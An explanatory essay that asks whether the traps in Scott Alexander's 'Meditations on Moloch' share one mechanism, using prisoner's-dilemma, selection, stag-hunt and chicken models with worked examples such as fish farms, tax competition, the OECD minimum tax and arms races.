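# Is "Moloch" One Mechanism? Collective Action Failure, Contests, Malthusian Dynamics and Selection Pressure Compared

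## The essay, its fourteen examples and the question they raise

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* is an essay about why people keep up arrangements that nearly all of them dislike. Alexander, an American psychiatrist, posted it on his blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. He calls such an arrangement a multipolar trap, in which competing parties end up worse off than they could be and none of them can stop it alone. His fourteen examples include arms races, starving rats and cancer, and he groups them all under the name Moloch.

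It is less clear that the fourteen examples share one cause. Game theorists would recognise some of them and evolutionary biologists others, and they would explain them differently. This matters because a solution that works on one kind of trap may do nothing for another.

The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", written in 1954 and 1955. In the Bible, Moloch is the idol to whom the Canaanites sacrificed children. In the second part of the poem, he stands for industrial and military America, with armies for fingers and windows for eyes. According to an article in the journal Historical Materialism, Ginsberg's annotations show that he took the word from a Fritz Lang film. Alexander reads the poem as the answer to the question of who keeps the present system going if everyone hates it. He does not believe in a demon, but he thinks picturing the system as an agent makes it easier to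 see how little it resembles one. El and Zou have since borrowed the name from Alexander for an AI research paper, as the linguistics blog Language Log noted in *Moloch's bargain*.

### The list

Before the numbered examples comes an invented one, which Alexander builds on a passing remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A country has two rules. Every person must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them. Everybody hates this and everybody obeys, because each person expects the others to enforce it. He admits that the case is contrived and moves on to what he calls real-world examples, although several of these are thought experiments too. In his order:

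1. The prisoner's dilemma: two players keep betraying each other, although both would gain if neither did.
2. Dollar auctions: under peculiar bidding rules, somebody can end up paying $10 for a one-dollar bill.
3. Fish farms: each owner on a lake saves money by switching off a pollution filter, and the dirty water costs all of them more than the filters did.
4. The Malthusian trap: on a crowded island, rats that give up art to look for food survive more often than rats that don't.
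5. Capitalism: a garment maker would like to pay his workers more, but cheaper rivals would bankrupt him.
6. The two-income trap: families take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, and end up with the same houses as before.
7. Agriculture: farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers, who may well have had the better life.
8. Arms races: countries pay for weapons that they would not need if their neighbours had none.
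9. Cancer: cells that put their resources into copying themselves outgrow the other cells, and the body dies.
10. The race to the bottom: governments cut taxes and regulations to lure businesses away from one another.
11. Education: students pursue degrees they may learn little from, because employers hire by degree.
12. Science: no researcher or journal gains by being the first to adopt stricter methods that yield duller results.
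13. Government corruption: officials keep subsidies to corporations going, for fear of losing corporate support to a rival.
14. Congress: members please their own districts at the country's expense, so that 9% of Americans liked Congress while 62% of those who knew their own representative approved of that person.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz repeats all fourteen examples in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. The Moloch page on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, leaves out cancer and Congress. Cancer is a significant omission because it is the clearest case on the list in which nobody decides anything.

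Alexander says of every example that an improvement is obvious from a "god's-eye view" but that nobody within the system can bring it about. The improvements include disarming, keeping the filters on and hiring people for what they can do. Alexander's description fits all fourteen examples, or nearly all, but it covers only the outcome, not how the parties reached it.

### Two summaries and a division

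Alexander specifies a mechanism in two other passages. In one, which follows the race to the bottom example, he writes that once one competitor learns to gain an edge by sacrificing something they all value, the rest must make the same sacrifice or lose their place to somebody less scrupulous. They all end up equally competitive again, but without the thing they valued.

After the Congress example, he gives a harsher version. Competitors for some goal get a chance to sacrifice another value for more of that goal. "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Relative positions end up about where they started, but everyone is worse off in absolute terms. This repeats until there are no other values left to trade away.

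The two passages describe different processes, though they look like paraphrases of each other and Alexander seems to treat them that way. In the earlier passage, a competitor either copies the sacrifice or is replaced by someone who does. The later passage leaves out copying, so all the change comes from some parties multiplying and others disappearing.

The harsher version also does not fit every example. Alexander offers it as the principle behind all the traps he has listed, yet he has just introduced education, science, corporate subsidies and Congress as a slightly different kind of trap. In those four, some outside force, usually social stigma, keeps competition from becoming a race to the bottom, so the system goes on working at a fairly high level while wasting resources in ways that nobody inside it can end. He restores the distinction a paragraph later. In the ten examples from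 the prisoner's dilemma to the race to the bottom, competition is so intense that whoever holds on to other values dies out. In the other four it is too weak for that, so the system survives but keeps failing to improve. Mowshowitz says that perfect competition wipes out all value, while imperfect competition wipes out most of the value people could have had.

This division sorts the examples by how hard the parties compete, which is reasonable, but it groups some very different cases together. The intense group includes both the two prisoners and the island of rats, although only the rats' case involves anyone dying out.

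### Why things are not worse already

Alexander gives four reasons why competition has not stripped away more of what people value. Each describes something that slows the process. He calls three of them bad reasons and one a good reason.

The first restraint on destructive competition that Alexander lists is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they can survive with almost any habit. Then they multiply and others arrive, until there is no surplus left. Alexander thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty now, which he calls the "dream time", a term he takes from the economist Robin Hanson.

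Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who cuts costs by withholding food and sleep soon gets less work out of his slaves, so competition between slave owners stops short of the worst possible treatment. A sect that wants as many children as possible is limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes.

Competitors also often have to please people to win, a limit on harmful competition that Alexander calls utility maximization. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't ruin the coffee, or Americans will stop buying it, and it can't cut wages too far, or the pickers will leave. Alexander stresses that this limit can easily fail. Customers might not know about a toxic pesticide, a baby boom could leave five applicants for every job, or a robot could pick coffee more cheaply than people can.

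The good reason is coordination, which he reduces to agreements plus a means of enforcing them. Governments supply both, as do guilds, religions and students who shun classmates for cheating. He also warns that the people who run such institutions compete for jobs and status themselves, and that an authority strong enough to enforce every agreement could also be a tyranny.

In *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2025), the blogger Jonah Wilberg takes the other three reasons to be bad because they are temporary. This fits the rest of Alexander's essay, where he argues that technology will wear them away. Mowshowitz doubts that the four reasons are the full list.

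The brakes also act on different things. A threat of punishment changes people's decisions, whereas a dead whale affects survival by feeding animals that would otherwise have starved.

### Two prisoners and an island of rats

In the standard story of the prisoner's dilemma, two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, are held in separate cells (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). Each may confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences on a firearms charge.

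If Cinque stays silent, confessing gets Tanya freedom instead of a token sentence. If he confesses, confessing gets her early parole instead of a long sentence. Confessing is therefore her dominant strategy, meaning it is best for her whatever he does. The same holds for him, so both confess, and both do worse than if they had kept quiet.

The result is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no single party gains by changing its own choice. Given that Cinque confesses, Tanya would only hurt herself by staying silent. A Nash equilibrium doesn't require a dominant strategy, as the country of electric shocks shows. No citizen there can gain by stopping alone, so universal obedience is a Nash equilibrium. But obeying is not a dominant strategy, because a citizen would be better off stopping if the others stopped shocking themselves and enforcing the rules.

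In the rat example, a sect gives up art to spend more time finding food, and in each generation its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats. After enough generations no rat makes art, because the artists leave fewer descendants. The rats never face a joint decision like the prisoners', and no one has to persuade the artists of anything.

Biologists describe this in terms of fitness, the expected rate at which a type survives and is copied. Some traits, in the words of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "fortuitously confer advantages on the organisms that bear them", and those organisms then have more offspring with the same traits. The definition uses the expected rate to exclude luck. If a falling rock kills one well-fed rat, that is not evidence about the fitness of its type.

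A small difference in fitness is enough for the food-finding sect to replace the artists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rat in a hundred belongs to the sect and that the sect multiplies 10% faster per generation than the artists do. The ratio of food-finders to artists starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it passes 99 to 1 after 97 generations. No rat in this calculation changes its habits except the sect's founders.

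A whole population can come to behave worse in two ways. In an incentive effect, the same parties change what they do because their incentives have changed. In a selection effect, each party behaves as before, but some kinds survive or multiply more than others, so the mix changes. The garment industry on Alexander's list could be an example of either. Owners might cut wages because they fear bankruptcy, or generous owners might keep wages up and go bankrupt, leaving the trade to owners who always paid badly. Average pay falls in both cases, so telling them apart would require following individual firms over time to see whether they cut pay or closed.

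Wilberg uses this kind of contrast to challenge the essay's own summaries. In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody learns to become more competitive, nobody dies out for refusing to defect, and no process continues until things can't get any worse. There is one round, and its result is worse for both players than another they could have had. (Alexander's players "keep" ending up with that result, and Mowshowitz reads the game as repeated, but repetition doesn't remove anybody either.) Wilberg thinks the rats, capitalism and cancer fit the summaries much better. He proposes an evolutionary model for them but grants that no single model would fit the whole list.

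Other readers go the opposite way. The Alignment Forum page defines Moloch as a bad Nash equilibrium, then quotes Alexander's passage about those who die out to explain how it arises. A Nash equilibrium doesn't require anyone to die out, so the page combines two ideas without noting the difference. Its example includes both. Scientists spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another, which is an incentive effect, and anyone who refused would soon lose their place to someone who didn't, which is selection.

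### Four questions to ask of any example

Identifying who acts in each example is a useful first step. In an arms race, the actors are governments. In cancer, they are the cells that multiply, while the patient, who is harmed, takes no part in the contest. Congress has at least two sets of actors, the members who decide how to vote and the voters who elect them. Treating "the system" as the actor makes it hard to tell whose incentives need to change.

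Some of the examples also mix changes in behaviour with changes in the population. Agriculture may have spread because foragers took up farming or because farmers' descendants took over the foragers' land. Alexander writes as if both were true, describing each tribe as facing a choice between farming and death, and farming civilizations as outcompeting nomadic ones. In the race to the bottom, a government may cut taxes to keep its businesses, or it may refuse, lose them and be replaced by a more compliant government.

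A third question is whether the best move depends on what others do. Tanya would do best to confess even if she knew for certain that Cinque would stay silent, so reliable information about his plans is no use to her. Such information would be very useful to a citizen of the shock country, who would put the electrodes down at once on learning for certain that the others had given up enforcement. Rats and cells make no plans, so for them the question is whether the fitness of one type depends on which other types are around.

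The examples also differ in what would stop them. For the prisoners, Alexander mentions a mob boss who threatens to shoot whoever defects, which works because it changes the consequences of confessing. In the shock country, an agreed date for stopping might be enough if people believed in it. A pact among the artistic rats would fail even if every artist kept it, because the rats outside the pact would still multiply faster. Stopping them would require changing which rats survive. The immune system does this in the body by killing cells that multiply when they shouldn't.

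## Prisoner's dilemmas and overused commons

Any two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma if its four payoffs come in the same order as in the two robbers' problem. Game theorists call these payoffs T, the temptation to defect on a partner who cooperates; R, the reward for cooperating together; P, the punishment for defecting together; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. The required order is T > R > P > S, and a common choice of numbers is 5, 3, 1 and 0.

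Defecting is dominant here, as confessing was for Tanya, because a defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so both players would still defect if R were 4.99 instead of 3.

### When the players meet again

The size of the payoffs starts to matter if the game may continue. Suppose that after every round there is a probability w of another one, and that both players follow a simple rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so two players who keep cooperating can each expect a total of R/(1 − w). A player who defects at once gets T in that round and P in every later one, which comes to T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

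R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual numbers, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, so the players need at least an even chance of meeting again. If the chance is 0.9, cooperating brings 30 in total and defecting brings 14. If it is 0.2, cooperating brings 3.75 and defecting brings 5.25. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the condition, because the expected future looks the same from every round.

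This shows only that cooperation can last. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gets only S. The rule also requires each player to see what the other did, and it fails if both know which round is last. Neither has future cooperation to lose in that round, so both defect. They then have none to lose in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first.

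### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's third example has the same structure with a thousand players. It comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, his critique of the belief that markets always do better than governments, which he wrote about five years before reposting it in 2017.

A thousand identical farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's unfiltered waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings by $1, so if nobody filters, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month and removes all of a farm's waste. If d farms don't filter, each of them earns 1,000 − d dollars a month, and each of the others earns 700 − d.

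| Farms that filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $700 | – |
| 999 | $699 | $999 |
| 600 | $300 | $600 |
| 301 | $1 | $301 |
| 0 | – | $0 |

An owner who switches off saves $300 and loses $1 to the farm's own waste, a net gain of $299. The gain is the same whatever the other owners do, so switching off is the dominant strategy. It also costs the other 999 farms $1 each, for a total of $999, more than three times the owner's gain.

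In Alexander's story, an owner, Steve, switches off his filter first and the others copy him. By the time 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600, less than he did when everyone filtered. He then persuades the others to sign a Filter Pact. One owner, Mike, stays out and makes $999, and the signatories gradually start to leave the pact. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries.

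With these payoffs, a pact can remain worthwhile for its members despite more defections than the story suggests. Mike alone does little damage, since the 999 others still earn $699 each, compared with nothing if the pact collapses. Any 301 owners gain by filtering together even if the other 699 never join. Each member earns $1 instead of nothing, while each free-rider earns $301.

The smallest worthwhile pact, with 301 owners, is also easier to hold together than one with all 1,000. If one of the 301 leaves, the remaining 300 earn nothing by filtering and have no reason to continue, so the deserter can expect to end up with nothing too. If one owner leaves a pact of 1,000, the rest still do well out of it and will probably continue, which is why leaving is so tempting. But the whole lake earns only $210,700 a month under the smaller pact, against $700,000 if everyone filters, and every owner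 would rather be one of the 699 who don't join.

In theory, repetition could also help the farmers. Putting their payoffs into the formula gives (999 − 700)/(999 − 0), or about 0.3, and the chance that a fish farm will be open next month is far higher than that. But cooperation would depend on the threat that if one owner stops filtering, which costs each of the others $1, they will all switch off their filters and give up $700 a month. One broken filter or one stubborn neighbour could therefore end cooperation on the whole lake.

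A lake like this is a commons, a resource that many people use and none of them can easily keep the others from using. Alexander argues that voluntary pacts fail in real commons, and he cites the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, where no crew wanted to fish less while its competitors caught the fish it left. That case is less clear than he makes it, because the regulator failed too. Canada set catch limits from the late 1970s, but it set them too high, partly because its scientists overestimated the stock, and it closed the fishery in 1992. Some fishing communities have also limited their own catches, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented.

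### Subsidies and Congress

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why corporate subsidies survive. The benefits go to a few and the costs fall on many, and small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake. A hypothetical $100 million subsidy to a single company would cost each of some 330 million Americans about 30 cents. The company can afford to hire lobbyists to defend it, but no taxpayer would give up an afternoon to save 30 cents. As with running a filter, a taxpayer who does nothing still benefits from other people's efforts, saving the same 30 cents if their campaign succeeds.

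Alexander puts the total at around $100 billion a year, or roughly $300 a person, so taxpayers as a group have good reason to object. He also writes that everyone knows abolition would be best, but the companies receiving the money presumably disagree, since this arrangement, unlike the fish farms, has winners. It is a collective action failure among the taxpayers, and perhaps among officials who would all prefer to refuse donations but fear that a rival will take them.

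Congress comes closer to the fish farms. Suppose a bridge costs $100 million and is worth $50 million to the district that gets it, and all 435 districts split the cost equally. The district pays about $230,000 for something worth $50 million, so its member should ask for the bridge. If all 435 members do the same, every district pays $100 million for a bridge worth $50 million to it. A district whose member asks for nothing still pays its share of the other 434 bridges.

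This would explain why voters like their own representative but dislike Congress. They see the bridge their member won for them and the cost of the bridges built elsewhere. They may also just prefer a familiar person to a distant institution. Repeated play doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because members of Congress work together for years, which makes it easier to keep a promise to vote for each other's bridges. Governments do sometimes break such habits, as New Zealand did when it abolished most of its farm subsidies in the 1980s.

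### The race to cut taxes

In the race to the bottom, the players are governments. If two countries each host companies with profits of 100 and tax them at 30%, each collects 30. If one cuts its rate to 20% and 80 of the other's profits move there, it collects 20% of 180, which is 36, and the other collects 6. If both cut, each collects 20. The payoffs of 36, 30, 20 and 6 form a prisoner's dilemma. Once both rates are at 20%, either country can gain by cutting again, because a rate of 15% would bring in 27 if another 80 moved. Nothing in the model stops the cuts before the rate is close to zero.

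This depends on how easily profits move. If only 20 of the 100 would leave, the first government to cut its rate would collect 24 instead of 30, so neither would cut. It also depends on the size of the countries. A small country has little revenue of its own to lose by cutting, and may do better under tax competition than if every country charged 30%. If it does, the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

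The evidence that countries race to the bottom is mixed. Many developed countries have cut corporate tax rates over recent decades, partly to attract investment, according to an explainer on the minimum corporate tax in the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026). The US rate on domestic profits was 35% before 2018 and is now 21%, according to the tax lawyers Armitage and Perez in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026* (2026). But governments might have cut rates for domestic reasons, so falling rates don't prove a race. There is better evidence from labour law, where William Olney's *A Race to the Bottom?* (2013) found that weaker employment protection attracted foreign investment and that countries weakened theirs in response to one another.

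However, 21% is still far from zero. Environmental rules also fit the model poorly. David Wheeler's *Racing to the Bottom?* (2001) found that air pollution was falling in major cities in China, Brazil and Mexico while those countries were drawing large amounts of foreign investment. Prakash and Potoski's *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006) found that firms adopted an environmental management standard more often when their country's main export markets had adopted it, so trade can even push standards up. A race to the bottom seems most likely where companies can move something cheaply, such as profits on paper, and where customers don't care.

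### The 15% floor

Governments have tried to stop the tax race by agreement. In 2021, more than 135 states joined a plan under the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that included a minimum tax of 15% on multinationals with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* (2026). The rules apply country by country, so a group that earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5% owes a further €10 million. *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), from the advisers' network GGI, explains who collects this extra tax. The low-tax country can collect it first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates may.

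This design changes the payoffs without a world government. A company pays about 15% either way, so a country that taxes below the floor attracts little business and loses revenue to other countries. Globes reports that Israeli finance officials defended their own law by arguing that other countries would collect any tax Israel didn't. Even in Ireland, long known for its 12.5% rate, the government expects the 15% rate to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

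The agreement was vulnerable to a large country refusing to take part. In January 2025, Donald Trump withdrew the United States by executive order, and his administration threatened to retaliate against countries that collected top-ups. A year later the 147 members of the OECD's tax forum agreed to a compromise, which the OECD describes in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax*. For financial years from 1 January 2026, corporate groups with a parent in an eligible country owe nothing under the two rules that let one country tax profits earned in another. Only the United States qualified at the time of the announcement, according to the accounting firm RSM. Countries can still collect top-ups on profits that American groups earn within their own borders.

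Zorka Milin, a corporate transparency campaigner quoted by the International Bar Association, says the compromise "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. That seems right. By GGI's count, more than 60 countries had implemented the tax by August 2026. But a low-tax country that mainly hosts American groups now has less reason to join, since other countries can no longer collect the tax it doesn't charge them. The United States does tax its companies' foreign income, generally at 14% or more. Armitage and Perez think the deal may encourage companies to locate there.

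Competition has also moved to things the floor doesn't cover. The rules exempt some income tied to payroll and physical assets and treat certain refundable tax credits favorably. Israel's finance ministry drafted new incentives for high-tech companies after legislators worried that firms would leave. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a minimum allowance for research spending and a narrower set of anti-avoidance rules, partly to improve competitiveness, but every member state must consent, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *EU Tax Simplification Series #1* (2026).

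Enforcement is still being developed. Countries have so far judged for themselves whether their laws comply, but peer reviews will replace these self-assessments, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *EU Tax Alert 217* (2026) reports that a Belgian court has allowed a challenge to the backstop rule to proceed to the EU's Court of Justice. The OECD's forum plans to assess the tax's effects by 2029, according to the accounting firm EY (2026), so it is too early to say how much competition the tax has stopped.

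### What slightly unselfish people can and can't do

People in experiments cooperate far more than the theory predicts. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found an average cooperation rate of 47%, although some of those games had many rounds. In the one-shot game that Khadjavi and Lange ran for *Prisoners and Their Dilemma* (2013), 37% of students and 56% of inmates of a German women's prison cooperated.

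The usual explanation is that players have social preferences, meaning that they care about fairness or about what the other person gets. If they care enough, they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the monetary payoffs have the structure of one.

According to one reply to Alexander, which builds on this, he assumes that people are entirely selfish, and many of his traps would disappear if they were only 95% selfish, because they would notice the trap and change the rules. The fish farmers could sign a contract that binds nobody until all 1,000 have signed and that a court then enforces. Each would be choosing between $700 with the contract and nothing without it. Mike could no longer stay out and enjoy the clean water, because there would be no contract without him.

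The contract improves on the Filter Pact, but 5% unselfishness doesn't explain why it works. Suppose an owner values a dollar in any other farmer's pocket at 5 cents. Running the filter gives the other 999 farms a dollar each, which is worth about $50 to her, but it costs her $299, so she switches it off. To keep it on, she would have to value each of their dollars at about 30 cents. In the two-player game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and gives the other player 3, so she would have to value the other's gains at two-thirds of her own. Mild altruism would be enough if the filter cost $50 a month, and many everyday problems take a similarly small sacrifice to solve, but it isn't enough for problems that demand much more.

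The contract depends on the court to enforce it, and Alexander already counts enforced agreements among the things that restrain competition. The unanimity rule also gives every owner a veto, so Mike or any other owner could refuse to sign until the others paid him. Such payments wouldn't change the lake's total profit of $700,000, but a thousand owners bargaining over them may never reach a deal.

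Good intentions can also fail because one person's action achieves nothing. In another of the FAQ's examples, a company with a million customers does something outrageous that earns it $10 million a year. Each customer spends $100 a year there and would pay $50 more elsewhere. A boycott costs the company more than it gains from the outrage only if more than 100,000 people join. A customer might gladly give up $50 to stop the outrage, but she can't stop it by boycotting alone.

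The reply is most convincing for small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly and have access to a court. Governments often have no such court. When the United States left the minimum tax agreement, nobody could fine it, and the other members negotiated an exemption instead.

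## Stag hunts, bad conventions and chicken

A player in a prisoner's dilemma has two reasons to defect: greed, if the other player might cooperate, and fear, if the other might defect. In a stag hunt only fear remains, but it can still leave everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated.

The stag hunt story goes back to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing.

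| Your choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to hares would see their payoff drop from 4 to 3. So is hunting hares, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would drop from 3 to 0. If p is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag brings 4p on average, which is more than the 3 from a hare only when p is above 3/4. If a hare were worth 1, the threshold would be 1/4.

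A hunter who is 70% sure that his partner will stay will therefore go after hares, although his partner has nothing to gain by deserting him. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives several reasons for such doubts: the partner might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a passing rabbit or, in a larger group, might distrust someone else. Voicing these doubts makes cooperation less likely, because the others then have more reason to expect the doubter to leave.

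Large groups need much more trust. Suppose ten hunters must all stay at their posts, and each has a 90% chance of staying. The chance that the other nine all stay is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so each hunter should go after hares. Each would need about a 97% chance of staying to make the stag worthwhile.

### Why an assurance is enough

A hunter who is certain that his partner will stay has no reason to leave. With these payoffs he can also believe his partner's promise to stay, because a partner who planned to hunt hares would get 3 either way and gain nothing by lying.

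Promises are less convincing in the version that Jervis applies to states. Cooperating there means disarming, and a state that intends to arm is better off if its neighbour disarms, so it would promise to disarm whatever its plans were. Jervis therefore recommends inspections, and splitting a large deal into small steps so that each side can check on the other before risking more.

A guarantee against loss also helps. If the village gave 2 to any hunter whose partner deserted him, the threshold would fall from 3/4 to 1/2. Deposit insurance prevents bank runs in the same way. Savers who know they will get their money back don't need to rush to withdraw it, so the insurer may never have to pay.

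### Traps made of expectations

Alexander's country of electric shocks is a stag hunt in which stopping is very risky. Suppose a citizen considers being killed 100 times as bad as a lifetime of daily shocks. She should stop shocking herself only if she is more than 99% sure that the others won't kill her for it. The rules also forbid speaking against them, so she can't easily find out how many people would like to stop.

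Real societies have escaped conventions like this. Many Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet because they feared nobody would marry the girls otherwise. In the late nineteenth century, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The political scientist Gerry Mackie credits these pledges with helping to end, within about a generation, a custom that had lasted many centuries. No court had to enforce the pledges, because a family that could count on finding husbands for its daughters had no reason to go back to binding.

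The fish farmers' contract needed a court to enforce it, because each owner could still gain by breaking it. In a stag hunt, the difficulty is getting everyone to switch together. Once they have, nobody gains by switching back alone, so the new arrangement needs no enforcement.

### Why nobody moves first

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasizes this difference in "Moloch's Toolbox", part of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He finds it unsurprising that people fail to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without enforcement, but he is frustrated when a society is stuck in one stable arrangement and a better one would be just as stable. He calls this an inferior equilibrium.

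One of his examples is Craigslist, a classified ads website where users can't rate each other. If someone launched a better site called Danslist, the first seller to move there would find no buyers, and the first buyer would find no sellers. Both groups would therefore stay on Craigslist, even if they would all prefer Danslist once the others had moved.

He uses a magical tower to explain the prestige of colleges. Only people with an IQ of at least 100 and some conscientiousness can enter, and entering takes four years off their lives. Employers have no other good way to identify able applicants, so they start to prefer people who have been inside, and the tower's owners can then charge a fortune for entry. When a cheaper tower opens, the best applicants still choose the old one because employers pay more for it, and employers pay more because the best applicants go there. An employer who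 hired from the new tower would get weaker staff, and a student who went there would get lower offers.

Scientific journals work much the same way in his account. Universities hire researchers who publish in prestigious journals, so researchers send those journals their best work, which keeps the journals prestigious. A university that ignored prestige would hire people other universities had passed over. An editor who demanded that other teams confirm a result before publication would lose striking papers to rival journals.

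Yudkowsky's remedy is a conditional commitment, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where nobody pays unless enough others do. People also have to trust whoever proposes the move and know that others do too. He notes that some editorial boards have resigned together and founded new journals, and their field has followed them, but says this is hard to organise.

The argument is convincing for the choice between Craigslist and Danslist, or between the two towers, but less so for education as a whole. Suppose every employer stopped looking at degrees. If degrees do reveal ability or persistence, a single employer could gain by looking at them again, and students would have a reason to go back to college. Which college counts as the best may be a convention that everyone could change together, but the demand for degrees would probably return unless employers had a cheaper way to judge applicants.

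Science also has features of both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Alexander's researcher won't adopt stricter statistics alone but would if everyone else did, as in a stag hunt. But if journals merely encouraged strict methods, a careless researcher with a spectacular finding could still get ahead of careful ones, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If journals rejected careless papers, researchers would have no reason to write them, so whether they face a stag hunt depends on what editors do.

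Some journals and fields have changed their standards. In 2004, the editors of a group of leading medical journals jointly announced that they would stop publishing clinical trials not registered in advance, and registrations rose sharply the next year. Because the journals acted together, none of them risked losing papers to the others in the group. Human genetics also changed, after many reported links between single genes and diseases failed to replicate. The field now expects a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, a million times smaller than the usual 0.05, and findings from large studies that meet this standard mostly replicate.

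### Chicken

In chicken, each side wants the other to yield, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. Biologists study the same structure as the hawk-dove game. Two animals want the same prize, worth 4. A hawk fights for it, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or losing 10 to injury, so each averages (4 − 10)/2, or −3.

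| Your choice | The other is a hawk | The other is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

The greed incentive from the prisoner's dilemma remains, because a player facing a dove gets 4 by playing hawk and only 2 by playing dove. But a player who expects a hawk does better by yielding, for 0 instead of −3, so neither choice is dominant.

If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 4 − 7h and a dove 2 − 2h. These are equal when h is 0.4. At that point, 16% of meetings end in a fight and everyone averages 1.2, compared with 2 if everyone yielded. The same figures apply to two people who each play hawk 40% of the time because they can't predict each other.

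The harm from fighting determines which game this is. If an injury reduced a hawk's payoff by only 2, two hawks would average 1 each, and the payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0 would form a prisoner's dilemma. If it reduced the payoff by 40, only 10% would be hawks, fights would break out in 1% of meetings, and the average payoff would rise to 1.8. Jervis similarly argues that when war is so damaging that two rival states both rank mutual defection last, their rivalry turns into chicken.

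In a stag hunt, a hunter who publicly commits to hunting stag gives his partner a reason to join him, and both get 4. But in chicken, a player who publicly commits to being a hawk gets 4 by leaving the other with nothing. Each chicken player therefore wants to commit first, and if both commit before learning what the other has done, they fight. Jervis lists other tactics with the same purpose, such as cutting off communications, seeming irrational and pretending not to understand the situation.

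Reassurance can also backfire, because a player who convinces her opponent that she will yield gives him a reason to play hawk. Even a friendly relationship can become a game of chicken if one side threatens to end it. Jervis gives the example of Charles de Gaulle, who won concessions by threatening to break up Europe's Common Market.

Players in a game of chicken need a rule about who yields, such as a traffic light or a coin toss. Nobody has to enforce the result of a toss, because the loser would rather yield than fight and the winner would rather take the prize than share it. Over many tosses each player averages a payoff of 2, though each would prefer a rule that favours him.

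### Arms races between states

Alexander explains arms races by the fear of invasion, but that fear is present in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. An arms race is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt if a government would still arm when it was sure that its rival would not.

Jervis begins with the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. The dilemma can arise even if neither state wants anything the other has.

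He argues that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how these combine. Suppose one country spends $100 million on weapons that could be used for an invasion, and its neighbour can offset each dollar of that spending with 50 cents. The neighbour spends $50 million. If its new weapons could also be used to attack, the first country replies at the same rate by spending another $25 million, and so on. The replies shrink, and total spending levels off at about $133 million for the first country and $67 million for its neighbour. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50 instead, the replies grow from $150 million to $225 million and keep growing. But if the neighbour can buy something that is useful only for defence, such as fortifications, the first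 country has no new threat to offset, and the race ends after one reply.

Jervis combines the two factors into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Arms races are likely and each side is tempted to strike first | The dilemma is milder, as in most periods of history |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay | States can be safe without threatening anyone |

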